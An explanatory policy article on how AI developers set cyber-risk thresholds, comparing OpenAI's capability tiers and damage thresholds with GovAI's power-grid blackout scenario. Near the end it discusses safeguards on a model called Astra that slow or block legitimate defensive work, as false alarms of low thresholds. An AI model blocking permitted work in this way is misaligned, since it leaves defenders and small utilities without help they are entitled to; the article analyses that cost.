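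Ability thresholds also can't distinguish between models that have reached the top level. On OpenAI's scale that level is Critical, so the scale can't separate Astra from a far more dangerous successor. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra had highlighted the growing risks.

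Other companies use different criteria. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, Google DeepMind considers both how likely misuse is and what its consequences would be when it chooses safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework. In its best-known decision, Anthropic judged a single model, Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to sell to the public.

### How much damage should count?

The law adds a threshold based on harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

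The same document sorts cyber ability into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier offers little more than public sources do, or gives technical help with known methods. A model in the middle tier lets small organisations do much more by automating work that used to hold them back. The top tier is defined almost the same way as Critical. The examples for the lowest tier include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations", although GovAI considers coordination the main obstacle to a catastrophic attack on the grid. The tiers mostly grade how technically advanced the model's help is, so they might miss a model that is ordinary at hacking but excellent at managing a hundred operations.

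GovAI's scenario implies that a blackout costs about $143 per person per day, which gives a rough idea of how large a blackout would reach each proposed threshold.

| Damage | Equivalent blackout lasting a week | Past event of roughly this cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 million people | Possibly Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
| $10 billion | 10 million people | NotPetya, 2017 |
| $100 billion | 100 million people | No known cyberattack |

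At the same daily cost, the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the best-known attack on a power grid, would have done about $8 million of damage even if everyone affected had lost power for the full six hours. The legal threshold is about 120 times that amount, but the criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline may have crossed it.

GovAI considers $100 billion in damage a poor trigger for costly safeguards against the grid scenario, because the threshold would either come too late or concern attackers whose behaviour AI might not change. An AI that let unskilled people do that much damage would probably be more dangerous in other ways, and the most capable states may not need its help.

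The argument about unskilled attackers is convincing only if the safeguards prompted by other dangers also cover cyberattacks. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons won't stop someone who wants help attacking a power station. Restrictions on who can use a model would cover both, so GovAI's argument is stronger if developers respond to the other dangers by limiting access than by adding filters for each subject.

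GovAI thinks $10 billion may be a more useful threshold because attacks of that size seem qualitatively easier. More groups are probably close to being able to carry one out, so help from AI is more likely to make the difference. A $10 billion threshold would also give an earlier warning. But NotPetya did about that much damage in 2017 without today's AI, so a model that could help Russia do it again wouldn't have added much. The threshold therefore has to specify who gains the ability as well as how much damage they could do.

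The same problem is worse for the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's framework, because more groups can already do that much damage. Whether a model "materially contributed" would depend on what the attackers could have done without it. The August warning about AI-written scripts was hard to interpret for the same reason.

A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work, including people's efforts to defend their own systems. If a company imposed such restrictions on every model that could contribute to $1 billion of damage, the restrictions might hinder small utilities more than the states and gangs that can turn to other models.

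A developer could test directly for the help that a $10 billion attack needs by checking whether a model lets a team of ten do what used to take 100. This test would reflect the real danger better than another set of hacking exercises, but it would be slower and more expensive to run.
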